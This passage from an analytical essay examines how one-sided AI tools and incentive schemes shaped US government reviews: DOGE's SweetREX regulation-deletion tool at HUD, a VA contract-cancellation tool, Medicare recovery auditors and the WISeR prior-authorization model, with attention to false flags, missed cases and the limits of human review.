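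DOGE's plan allowed only 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. Agreeing with a proposal takes a few seconds, but an employee who spends ten minutes reading the section and its statute has two minutes left to write three or four sentences making the case for keeping it.

There is a reasonable argument that the government should have to justify keeping each rule, since it makes people obey them. However, agencies usually have to explain a rule when they adopt it, and the guide doesn't direct reviewers to that explanation. An employee who has never worked on the rule may not know why it exists, and the default is then to eliminate it.

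Staff could also suggest two kinds of changes other than deletion. They could mark a section as needing substantive revision "as a last resort", if rewriting it was the main way to reduce the burden, and they could suggest minor revisions that followed from a deletion. DOGE invited staff to list further eliminations that the tool had missed, but the spreadsheet had no column for rules that were missing or too weak. An employee who wanted a stronger rule could still write it into the draft documents later, where the guide says additions belong. But the AI would not have searched for the weakness, and nothing in the process would have prompted the employee to look for it.

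The instructions also seem to set a low threshold for flagging. The stated goal was to eliminate provisions that "may represent potential overreach", which would cover a rule that is very probably lawful. One slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", however, and HUD withheld its contents along with the main prompt, which was more than 8,000 words long. Outsiders can't tell how much evidence the model needed before proposing a deletion, or whether the prompt included a warning against proposing too many.

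DOGE advertised 13 features of the tool, including that it "quantifies eliminations through wordcount". Word count is a poor measure of progress even for someone who only wants to reduce burdens. Suppose a regulation makes landlords file a yearly report, and a 150-word clause exempts anyone with fewer than five flats. Deleting the exemption shortens the regulation but requires small landlords to file the report. Accuracy is not among the 13 features. DOGE's comparison marked its own tool "yes" on every feature and "other AI" "no" on every one, but DOGE gave no test results.

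### Errors and results

One HUD employee told the Washington Post that the tool had made several errors. In several places, it reported that the people who wrote the regulations had misunderstood the law. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes the employee as saying that in a few of these cases "the AI read the language wrong, and it is actually correct".

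These were false positives, which staff are likely to notice because they review the proposed deletions. They are much less likely to notice a weak rule that the tool failed to flag, because nothing draws their attention to it.

Nobody has published an error rate for SweetREX. The employee's account is consistent with either five mistakes in the 1,083 sections or two hundred. HUD could get a useful estimate quite cheaply by asking lawyers to judge 100 of the flagged sections without seeing the tool's verdicts, which would take 200 hours at two hours a section. If they found 20 of them sound, the share of false flags among all flagged sections would probably be between 13 and 29 per cent. Checking a sample of unflagged sections for faults in both directions would also show what the tool was missing.

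The released documents don't show whether HUD rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, doesn't show this either. HUD didn't answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and its public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool. In its slide deck, DOGE claimed that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

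The government-wide cuts don't seem to have happened on anything like the planned scale. DOGE meant to finish by 20 January 2026, but Ascher and Lewis noted that the expected surge in proposals had not reached OIRA in the autumn of 2025. Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* that the administration's regulatory plan of July 2026 targets 702 rules. That is less than 1 per cent of DOGE's 100,000, although the two counts may use different units, since a single rule can change many sections.

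The work has continued in other forms. Scott Langmack, who worked with Sweet at HUD, is now executive director of deregulation AI at OMB, according to a July 2026 WIRED article that fast-feed reposted. The name of one of Langmack's files that HUD withheld refers to a "GPT defined" method of economic analysis and includes what looks like a date in November 2025. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has also released records confirming that it used AI in repealing guidance documents.

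### Staff control as a safeguard

DOGE responded to concerns about errors by saying that HUD staff made all the decisions. They could reject any verdict and restore any clause. They could also exclude a section from the process, for example because a separate rulemaking already covered it or because the agency had negotiated the rule with the affected parties. Lawyers then reviewed the drafts, and a repeal still had to go through OIRA and usually public comment. A tool that sets each regulation beside its statute and explains its verdict could also help these reviewers, who would otherwise do the legal research by hand.

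These are meaningful powers, but staff need time and legal help to use them. The Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that HUD's Office of General Counsel had lost 39 per cent of its staff by June 2025, including many managing attorneys. If the workload had stayed the same, each remaining lawyer would have had about 64 per cent more to do. The staff guide seems to allow for a shortage, since DOGE's team would discuss proposed changes with staff and "at times, with one or more attorneys when they are available".

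Public comments might reveal problems that the staff miss. DOGE estimated that its software would cut the work of analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments from ten hours to 12 minutes, which leaves about 0.007 seconds of human attention for each comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's starting assumptions were "wildly incorrect", because review and analysis often took weeks even for rules that the department wanted to issue quickly. If the agency selects arguments from an AI summary, an objection that the software misfiles may also never reach anyone who understands it.

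If these checks fail and HUD repeals a rule unlawfully, the repeal may not save anyone money. Nicholas Bagley, the OIRA critic mentioned earlier, told the Washington Post that companies tend to be uncomfortable ignoring a rule the government has repealed illegally. They may keep paying to comply while the courts decide.

Staff control can also do little about rules that are too weak, because the tool proposes only deletions. Like the perfect reviewer in the earlier model, staff who judged every proposed deletion correctly would still leave those rules unchanged.

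### Prompts, disclosure and the courts

Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue that an agency can't simply adopt an AI's proposals. When an agency bases a rule on a mathematical model, courts expect it to explain the model's assumptions and methods. By the same reasoning, an agency that relies on a language model should explain how it wrote the prompt and checked the results.

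Ascher and Lewis also raise a point about prejudgement that closely fits SweetREX. A court can disqualify an official who has "an unalterably closed mind" about a rulemaking, though they know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. Even an opinionated official can be persuaded by a good comment, but a model whose prompt allows it to find only reasons for deletion may be unable to report that a comment has undermined the case for deleting. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that agencies may never hand over this much of the work, and cite a former DOGE general counsel who says human lawyers and policy experts still have substantial work to do.

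The public can't judge any of this without knowing when agencies use AI and what they ask it to do. No American law expressly requires an agency to disclose that AI helped to write or repeal a rule, according to the article that fast-feed reposted. Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that existing law may already require much of this disclosure, because agencies must reveal the important facts and assumptions behind a proposed rule. Governing for Impact has tested the idea in a formal comment on a proposed civil service rule, asking the agency for its prompts, the AI's outputs and the checks that staff had made. Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, as Skerry (2026) explains in a memo for the group.

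HUD withheld more than 100 documents from Democracy Forward, some as "deliberative AI input". The FOIA exemption it cited protects frank discussion among officials before they reach a decision. Harper says in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* that HUD extended this protection to AI prompts without apparent precedent. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that computers "are not entitled to candor".

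Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard, has some sympathy for officials who don't disclose their prompts. Officials often need several prompts to work through a problem, and Fagan compares this to searching the web for how others have handled it, which nobody expects them to disclose. This is a fair reason to keep rough attempts private, but a much weaker one for the prompt that DOGE actually ran on HUD's regulations, because that prompt set the standard for judging them.

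Democracy Forward is suing for more of the records. Its *FOIA Lawsuit* describes a suit against HUD and the State Department that seeks, among other things, documents on AI-proposed repeals at HUD. The complaint in a second suit cites SweetREX, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The defendants in that suit are the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, HUD, OMB and the General Services Administration. In January 2026 they filed an answer denying every allegation they did not specifically admit (U.S. Office of Personnel Management, 2026).

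On 13 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a related dispute over DOGE's records, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (2026). The justices will review a lower court's decision to allow limited fact-finding on whether DOGE is an agency subject to FOIA, according to Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute*. The outcome could affect access to DOGE's own files, but HUD must answer FOIA requests either way. All three cases are about records, so none will decide whether an AI-assisted repeal is lawful.

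### San Francisco's search for reporting requirements

Stanford University's RegLab, a research group that works with governments on AI, and the San Francisco City Attorney's office have used AI more carefully to look for outdated law. They searched the city's code for passages that require officials to produce reports. These requirements accumulate over decades, and staff can keep writing reports that nobody reads.

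The RegLab team measured the search tool's accuracy by comparing its results with lists of legal provisions that people had already compiled. City lawyers then reviewed the tool's results for San Francisco's code, and City Attorney David Chiu proposed legislation in 2025 to remove or change some of the requirements.

The city's AI had to determine whether a passage required a report. This is a factual question on which competent lawyers will usually agree, so precision and recall are straightforward to measure. Suppose the code contains 500 reporting requirements, and the tool flags 475 of them along with 25 passages that require no report. Its precision and recall are both 95 per cent. A lawyer can discard the 25 false flags by reading them, and the 25 missed requirements stay in force as before. The city left people to judge whether a report was worth the effort. SweetREX combined the two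 decisions by proposing a deletion as soon as it found that the law didn't require a section.

San Francisco's project was still one-directional in purpose. It was meant to cut reports, not to find where the city should report more. But a complete list of reporting requirements also helps people who want better reporting, because they can use it to find duties that departments have been ignoring.

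## An AI tool for cancelling veterans' health contracts

In March 2025, a few months before DOGE drew up its plan for SweetREX, a DOGE engineer wrote a smaller tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and hires companies for work ranging from blood analysis to landscaping. The tool sorted VA's contracts into "munchable" and "not munchable". Its prompts are public, whereas HUD withheld SweetREX's main prompt.

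The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had founded an e-commerce company and had no experience in government or health care. A presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review all their contracts, and VA had at least 76,000. Lavingia recalls in *DOGE Days* that staff had been finding the contract documents by hand and contacting the people responsible for each one. He proposed a script that would use an AI model to flag contracts "for potential cancellation". He finished the first version on his second day, using AI to write some of the code.

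### Two passes over the first few pages

The tool processed each contract in two passes, according to the prompt text in ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. In the first pass, the model extracted ten details, including the contract number, vendor, total value and a description of the work, and was instructed to write "Not found" for any that were missing. In the second, it judged whether the contract was "munchable". Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words.

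Lavingia's basic rule was to cancel anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". The prompt's instructions were to keep bedside nurses and consultants whose work VA couldn't do itself, and to cancel services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and services that employees could easily take over. It included many examples of each kind but no principle for deciding the many cases in between. For example, the tool flagged several internet contracts as too far from clinical care, though a modern hospital can't function without an internet connection. Some of the examples also conflict. "Maintenance of critical medical equipment" is on the list to keep, but "healthcare technology management", a common hospital term for looking after medical equipment, is listed as munchable.

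The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those valuations total $37 billion, about a tenth of the yearly total Lavingia gives for the whole department. The leaked files contained at least some results from the first runs, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, so the version Lavingia later deployed in VA's cloud may have done better.

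More than 500 contracts were on the list because VA staff could supposedly do the work. That is sometimes true. A post quoted in *DOGE Days* describes a contract for minor website changes that cost about $380,000 a month, until VA gave the work to one employee for about ten hours a week. But VA's ability to take over a service depends on which staff are available, and a contract doesn't contain that information. VA had a hiring freeze at the time and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs. Cary Coglianese, the law professor who co-wrote *Deregulatory Deceptions*, told ProPublica that services of this kind are often cheaper to buy and that bringing them in-house could draw staff away from patients.

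The tool read only existing contracts and looked only for ones to cancel, so it could not find services that VA should buy more of, or work done by VA staff that a contractor could do better or more cheaply. Its price check was also one-directional, because the model was meant to flag maintenance contracts that seemed too expensive, but not ones priced so low that the contractor might be skipping inspections.

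### The ceiling-lift contract

Hospital staff use ceiling lifts to reposition patients. One VA contract paid for preventive maintenance of these lifts at several medical centres, including three sites in Maryland, and described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The tool's first pass recorded "not found" in every field, but the second pass still labelled the contract "munchable".

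The model's stated reason was a lack of evidence that the contract involved "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", so it treated the work as administrative and therefore munchable. It would lack such evidence for any document it couldn't read, and treating the work as administrative was a guess that favoured cancellation. If the model had read the contract, the prompt's exception for critical medical equipment should have kept the contract from being labelled munchable.

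Missing information is sometimes evidence. Suppose that 95 per cent of patient-care contracts and 20 per cent of other contracts mention care in their first 2,500 words, and that the two kinds are equally common. If a readable contract doesn't mention care, the chance that it is for patient care drops from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. But the ceiling-lift record also lacked a contract number and a vendor, which every contract has. The tool had most likely failed to read the document, which could happen with a necessary contract about as easily as with a wasteful one, so the probability of waste should have stayed where it was before the tool ran.

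If 10 per cent of VA's contracts are wasteful, that probability is 10 per cent. By the formula given earlier, cancelling on that basis makes sense only if keeping a wasteful contract does more than nine times as much harm as cancelling a necessary one. It would have been sensible to ask a person to read the document, but the tool gave this contract the same label as contracts whose text it had analysed and classified as wasteful. An employee would have had to read the explanation to notice the difference.

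The second pass needed a third answer, such as "not enough information". In the parts of the prompt that ProPublica printed, the only alternative to the two verdicts is "N/A", which was for contract modifications. SweetREX's instructions made deletion the default for staff, whereas here the model adopted a similar default without being told to. A tool that kept every contract unless there was clear proof of waste would make the opposite mistake of keeping a wasteful contract because its file was unreadable.

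Missing information did protect contracts from one of the tool's other tests. The prompt included an instruction to flag diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, but the model flagged very few contracts on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract are unlikely to mention such programmes. The model needed evidence in the text either to flag a contract as a diversity programme or to exempt it as patient care, so cutting off the text made both outcomes less likely.

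### Corrections for one kind of error

The prompt also contains a list of "clarifications based on past analysis errors". All three items are things the tool should have flagged: managing drugs over their life cycle (as distinct from supplying them), backup administrative roles, and extensions to renovation contracts that aren't directly tied to patient care. ProPublica found no clarification that corrected a false flag. Lavingia thought the list probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". The numbering starts at 2, and he guessed that he had left out the first item because he disagreed with it.

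Each of these corrections may have been right. The two overlapping bell curves used earlier can show the effect of making only this kind of correction. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 contracts are wasteful, and that on average they look two standard deviations more suspicious than the others. The tool's owner hears only about missed cases, and lowers the threshold for flagging by half a standard deviation after each complaint.

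| Version of the prompt | Wasteful contracts flagged | Missed cases | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 31 | 60 |
| After one revision | 84 | 16 | 143 |
| After two | 93 | 7 | 278 |
| After three | 98 | 2 | 450 |

The three revisions find 29 more wasteful contracts but add 390 false flags. An owner who counts only missed cases sees steady improvement and has no reason to stop until none are left. If the owner had counted both kinds of error equally, they would have raised the threshold at the start instead of lowering it, because raising it by half a standard deviation cuts total errors from 91 to about 70.

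In principle, a narrow clarification, such as a rule about backup administrative roles, changes the verdict only on those roles. But general wording can shift a model's threshold, as Shahriar and colleagues found with code review, and Lavingia's prompt included some general wording too. It told the model to "be more aggressive about termination" with open-ended contracts, under which VA orders goods or services as it needs them, unless the contracts were for core medical services or benefits processing.

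Lavingia did try to prevent some false flags. The prompt exempts 17 kinds of audit and inspection, such as safety reviews of nursing homes, and the list is so specific that somebody may have written it after the tool wrongly flagged such contracts. The model still flagged many audit contracts as "soft services". It flagged one even though it described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and the prompt exempted audits of medical billing.

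The hospital staff who relied on the contracts were best placed to notice false flags, but they joined the process after Lavingia had handed over the list. An objection at that stage might save one contract, but it would improve the tool only if somebody reported it to the person writing the prompt.

### What a better model would have fixed

Many of the tool's errors had nothing to do with its one-directional objective. Lavingia had to use an older OpenAI model that VA had already paid for, and he blamed a lack of time and proper tools for some of the flaws. The main errors had different causes and would need different remedies:

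| Error | Main cause | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts wrongly valued at $34 million | Asking a model for figures that public databases already hold | Look the figures up |
| Audits flagged despite the exceptions | A weak model and a long, contradictory prompt | A newer model and clearer instructions |
| Verdicts based on the first few pages | The 10,000-character limit | A model that can take the whole contract |
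| A blank record counted towards cancellation | No way to answer "not enough information" | Add that answer |
| No corrections for false flags | Feedback about missed cases only | Check samples of flagged and unflagged contracts |

Experts told ProPublica that other OpenAI models available then could take more than 50 times as much text, so the third error was avoidable. A model given the whole document would also produce fewer blank records. But a better model would not change the feedback, and it might follow one-sided instructions more thoroughly.

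Cancer registries are a likely example. The prompt lists "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services" as munchable, and these are routine tasks in keeping a registry of cancer patients and their treatment. Even a model that interpreted a registry contract correctly would likely flag it, because it would be following the prompt. ProPublica reported that hospital staff warned in internal emails about cancelled registry contracts. DOGE had marked one "for immediate termination", though that mark may not have come from the tool.

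### Human review

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and that staff later corrected the wrong values. In a statement to ProPublica, VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by employees, including the career experts responsible for each contract. He also said that VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

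How much protection this gave depends on the conditions in which people reviewed the list. The best evidence comes from an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived. One employee recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a contract. An internal email limited the explanation of why a contract was "essential" to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or roughly 40 words. Staff who found a termination unacceptable had to raise it with their superiors. If nobody objected in that round, the contract stayed on the list, so silence counted towards cancellation, much as the blank record did for the ceiling lifts.

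On 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions (a contract can include several separate orders) and had less than 11 hours to review and report on them, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), the blog Bureaucracy Times' account of a report by VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog. Some offices didn't finish, but VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. VA had written a questionnaire to help staff judge each contract, but they had too little time to use it properly.

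A few days later, VA announced $2 billion in savings from cancelled contracts, but by the next afternoon it had paused the cuts to review them "line-by-line" (Federal Times, 2025). In early March, VA (2025) announced it was cancelling 585 contracts after reviewing nearly 2,000. In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, lawmakers wrote that VA, when describing this review, had admitted to initially disregarding its experts' feedback. The pause suggests that VA could correct itself under criticism. Staff may also have had more time with the AI tool's list a few weeks later, but VA has not published the deadlines or the share of flags staff rejected.

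### What later inquiries found

By June 2025, ProPublica had identified at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Two dozen is only about 1 per cent of the flagged contracts, which would fit Lavingia's account that others vetted the list. But the true number may be higher, since VA was refusing to release details, and some of these contracts might have ended without the tool.

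Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the inspector general to investigate. The resulting report, published in September 2026, covered 2,210 contract actions and found that VA had terminated 435 of them, worth about $1.1 billion. VA had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775, according to Mordowanec's *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (2026). VA had initially reported $120.9 billion, about 110 times as much, according to Oliverio's *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026).

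VA had told Congress in July 2025 that it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts. The inspector general found only 366 such contracts, of which VA later reinstated 17. The rest were mostly supply and health care orders that had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. An official told investigators that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

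Errors that didn't involve a language model inflated these totals. VA's dashboard miscalculated contract values, listing a $74 million contract at more than $21 billion, and the officials who compiled the lists didn't know the terminology. Similar errors occurred elsewhere in the government. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that DOGE had claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department contract that nobody had terminated or reduced.

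*VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that contracting officers generally complied with the rules for ending contracts. Of 267 terminations that reached a settlement, 150 cost the government nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total. But the government can terminate a contract "for convenience" whenever it considers it in its interest, so an officer can follow the rules and still end a contract that a hospital needs.

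Officials said the terminations had "no negative impact". Benjamin Ambrose had worked under one of the cancelled contracts, fixing errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He had told lawmakers in June 2025 that nobody was left at VA to do that work. The inspector general's totals don't show how common such cases were, or how many of the 435 terminations began with a flag from the AI tool.

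## Medicare reviewers paid from the savings they find

A reviewer's pay can make a search one-directional even if nobody writes a biased prompt. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, has two schemes that pay reviewers this way. In the older one, private companies called Recovery Audit Contractors check bills Medicare has already paid and earn a share of the improper payments they identify. In the newer one, which began in January 2026, technology companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they turn down a request for treatment.

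MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, cites an official estimate of $28.8 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025 in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly (*Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments*, 2026). The estimate includes underpayments and bills with too little paperwork, so much of it may not be fraud.

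### Overpayments and underpayments

On paper, the auditors search in both directions. The law also lets them earn money for finding underpayments, and CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare for Fiscal Year 2016* cites a legal duty to report to Congress on both kinds of error. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the agency that runs Medicare.) The results have still been lopsided:

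| Period | Overpayments found | Underpayments found | Underpayments as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year trial, to March 2008 | $993 million | $38 million | 4% |
| Fiscal 2011 | $797 million | $142 million | 15% |
| Fiscal 2013 | $3,650 million | $102 million | 3% |
| Fiscal 2016 | $404 million | $69 million | 15% |

The trial figures come from *CMS issues report on Medicare demonstration* (2008), and the 2011 figures come from CMS. The other two rows come from Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress* and Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare auditors saved program $214M in FY 2016 and 7 other things*.

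These totals don't prove that the auditors neglected underpayments. Hospitals have more reason to look for their own underbilling than for their overbilling, so most of the errors left for an auditor may be overpayments.

Between 2011 and 2013, the overpayments that auditors found more than quadrupled, while the underpayments they found fell by 28 per cent. If the auditors had simply checked more bills for both kinds of error, both totals should have risen. The extra effort seems to have gone into finding overpayments, though the mix of bills may also have changed.

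Paying auditors the same percentage for overpayments and underpayments wouldn't make them search equally for both. Suppose an hour spent reviewing hospital admissions turns up $3,000 in overpayments on average, and an hour spent looking for underbilling turns up $500. With a 10 per cent fee for either, the auditor earns $300 an hour from the first and $50 from the second, so will spend every hour on admissions. That is efficient if CMS only wants to correct as many dollars as possible. If it also wants to find underpaid hospitals, it would have to pay six times the rate for underpayments or require auditors to spend some hours looking for them.

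### What appeals can measure

Hospitals and doctors can appeal against a finding, and published success rates vary widely. In fiscal 2011 they won nearly 44 per cent of the claims they appealed, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Snell gives 18.1 per cent for 2013. HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018) reports that the success rate for hospital claims under Part A, which covers inpatient care, rose from 22 per cent in 2015 to 38 per cent in 2016. HealthExec's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy* gives the highest figure, citing a finding by the health department's inspector general that hospitals won 72 per cent of their appeals over inpatient denials.

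These rates cover different years, providers and kinds of claim, and none is the share of all findings that were wrong. We can get a little closer to that share for 2013. Providers appealed 500,629 claims, or 30.7 per cent of the overpayment findings, so the auditors made about 1.63 million findings. Some claims went through several levels of appeal, bringing the total number of appeals to 836,849. If the 18.1 per cent refers to that total, providers won about 151,000 appeals, equal to 9 per cent of all findings. Providers had not appealed 69 per cent of the findings, so the appeals can't show how many of those were wrong.

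Suppose two auditors each make 1,000 findings. For each auditor, providers appeal 100 findings and win 70 of those appeals, and the appeal judges are always right.

| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Findings appealed | 100 | 100 |
| Findings overturned | 70 | 70 |
| False flags nobody appealed | 0 | 630 |
| False flags as share of all findings | 7% | 70% |

Providers facing the first auditor can tell which findings are wrong, and they contest all of those plus a few others. Providers facing the second contest only the largest bills, because appealing a small one costs more than it could recover. The findings on large bills are wrong just as often as the rest. Both auditors have a reversal rate of 70 per cent.

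Cost is an obstacle to contesting a finding. RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication, reports that 43 per cent of hospitals spent over $10,000 managing the audits in 2016, and another 24 per cent spent over $25,000.

CMS argued that a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the auditor was wrong. That is fair, since a hospital might produce a missing record only on appeal, or two competent reviewers might disagree about whether a patient needed to stay overnight. CMS also said its own data showed the auditors to be fairly accurate. That could be true even with a high reversal rate, as the first auditor in the table shows. An independent reviewer would have to check a random sample of findings, including those nobody appealed, to find out how accurate the auditors were.

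Appeals also can't reveal missed cases, because a hospital doesn't appeal when an auditor overlooks an overpayment. An auditor who flagged only the most blatant errors could miss nearly everything else and still have an excellent record on appeal.

### Returning the fee

CMS tightened the rules after complaints. Auditors must now return their fee when a provider wins an appeal. HealthExec reports that they must also employ a medical director and work more closely with the contractors that process Medicare's bills.

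Having to return the fee for an overturned finding only weakly deters auditors from reporting doubtful ones. Suppose an auditor would earn 10 per cent of a $10,000 finding but thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is wrong. If providers appeal 30 per cent of wrong findings and always win, the auditor has only a 24 per cent chance of losing the $1,000 fee. Reporting the finding is still worth $760 to the auditor on average. Because the auditor can lose no more than the fee, reporting the finding pays better than staying silent. In this example, CMS would have to add a penalty of about $3,200 for each overturned finding to remove the incentive to report.

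The net amount returned to Medicare did fall by 91 per cent in 2015, to about $142 million, but apparently for other reasons. LaPointe reports in *Net Medicare Improper Payment Recoveries Dropped 91% in 2015* that CMS attributed the drop to procurement delays and to patient status reviews, which assess whether a hospital should have admitted somebody as an inpatient.

### How WISeR pays for refusals

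When an auditor wrongly flags a bill, the hospital loses money, but the patient has already had the treatment. The newer scheme reviews most requests before treatment, so a wrong flag can leave a patient without care. Private insurers often require such advance approval, called prior authorization, but traditional Medicare had rarely required it.

CMS set out the terms of the scheme, called WISeR, in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). The scheme runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and one company reviews requests in each state. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, some neck and knee operations, and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS sought to exclude emergency care and anything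 else that would be dangerous to delay.

A doctor sends the company a request with supporting records. Software can approve the request without human help, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient without sending a request, but the company may then review the bill before Medicare pays it.

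The company earns money for each refused request that doesn't later lead to a paid claim:

payment = s × A × (1 − r) × q

Here s is the company's share of the savings, A is the average amount Medicare paid for such claims in the region over the previous year, r is the proportion of claims that Medicare's own contractors used to refuse as medically unnecessary, and q is an adjustment for quality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, puts the company's share at up to 20 per cent in its account of its lawsuit against CMS for records about the scheme. If the average claim is $2,000 and the contractors used to refuse 3 per cent, the company earns 0.20 × $2,000 × 0.97, or $388, for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

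CMS has closed some obvious loopholes. A company can't collect twice by refusing the same request again within 120 days, and it loses the payment if the doctor later wins an appeal. CMS intends to pay for preventing unnecessary care, but the formula counts any refused request that is never paid. If a doctor's office gives up on a valid request because nobody has time to resubmit it, the company still earns $388.

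The quality adjustment is meant to discourage this, but the records EFF obtained show that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. With the full 10 per cent cut, the company still earns $349 for the refusal in the example. It could more than make up for the cut by refusing 12 per cent more requests. CMS can, however, withhold all payment or remove a company from the scheme.

The most useful part of the quality score is an audit of whether the company's decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules. If the auditors sample both approvals and refusals, the audit would be a much better measure of error than a reversal rate, because it can catch mistakes in both and doesn't depend on appeals.

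CMS was also considering an exemption for doctors who get at least 90 per cent of their requests approved. This would spare careful doctors a lot of paperwork, but only if the company reviews their requests accurately. If it wrongly refuses 12 per cent of sound requests, a doctor who makes only sound requests will average 88 per cent approval and usually miss the exemption.

### The first year

In Texas, the company approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after human review. These figures come from a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's complaint and reported by AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine. Of every 100 requests, human reviewers therefore approved 22 of the 38 that had not been approved at first. That suggests they did more than confirm the software's initial results, although it doesn't show whether they were right about the other 16.

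The same analysis gives an approval rate of 92 per cent for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The comparison is a little unfair to WISeR, because CMS chose services that it already suspected were wasteful. Hughes (2026) also reports, in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, that refusal rates among private insurers ranged from 2 to 25 per cent in 2025.

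Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington state, is harder to defend. It refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and together with one other company it refused over 20,000, according to EFF. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Poor paperwork from doctors new to the system could account for some of the refusals.

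In Ohio, the reviewing company, Innovaccer, may instead have approved too many requests. It told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request automatically until it was. Any wasteful requests in that period would have been approved, and no appeal would reveal them. Innovaccer would have earned nothing from those approvals, so it had a financial reason to finish the software.

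Many patients waited much longer than the three days CMS allowed for a decision. CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, and EFF's records include one request that went unanswered for 83 days. According to Hanson, 16 hospitals in Washington state told their trade association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, although patients used to have the whole procedure within about two. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed the rushed start. Delay alone doesn't earn them anything, but it can have the same effect as a refusal if the patient gives up.

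CMS has promised an independent evaluation, but the first evidence on the scheme's effects came from health policy researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15 per cent relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. These figures include the effect of doctors no longer requesting some treatments, which does not appear in data on refusals or appeals.

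As a check, the researchers looked at services that CMS had planned to include but then left out, and found no significant change. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports raw figures showing that use of these services fell by 2 per cent in the six states and rose by 5 per cent elsewhere. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the main result, so something other than WISeR may explain a small part of the drop.

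The effect on injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second. The companies may have refused fewer sound requests, or doctors may have learned to word unsound ones so that they were approved. Both explanations fit the data on injection rates, but they have opposite implications for patients. Neprash says that the study can't show whether the lost care was "wasteful or necessary".

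### The case for refusing care

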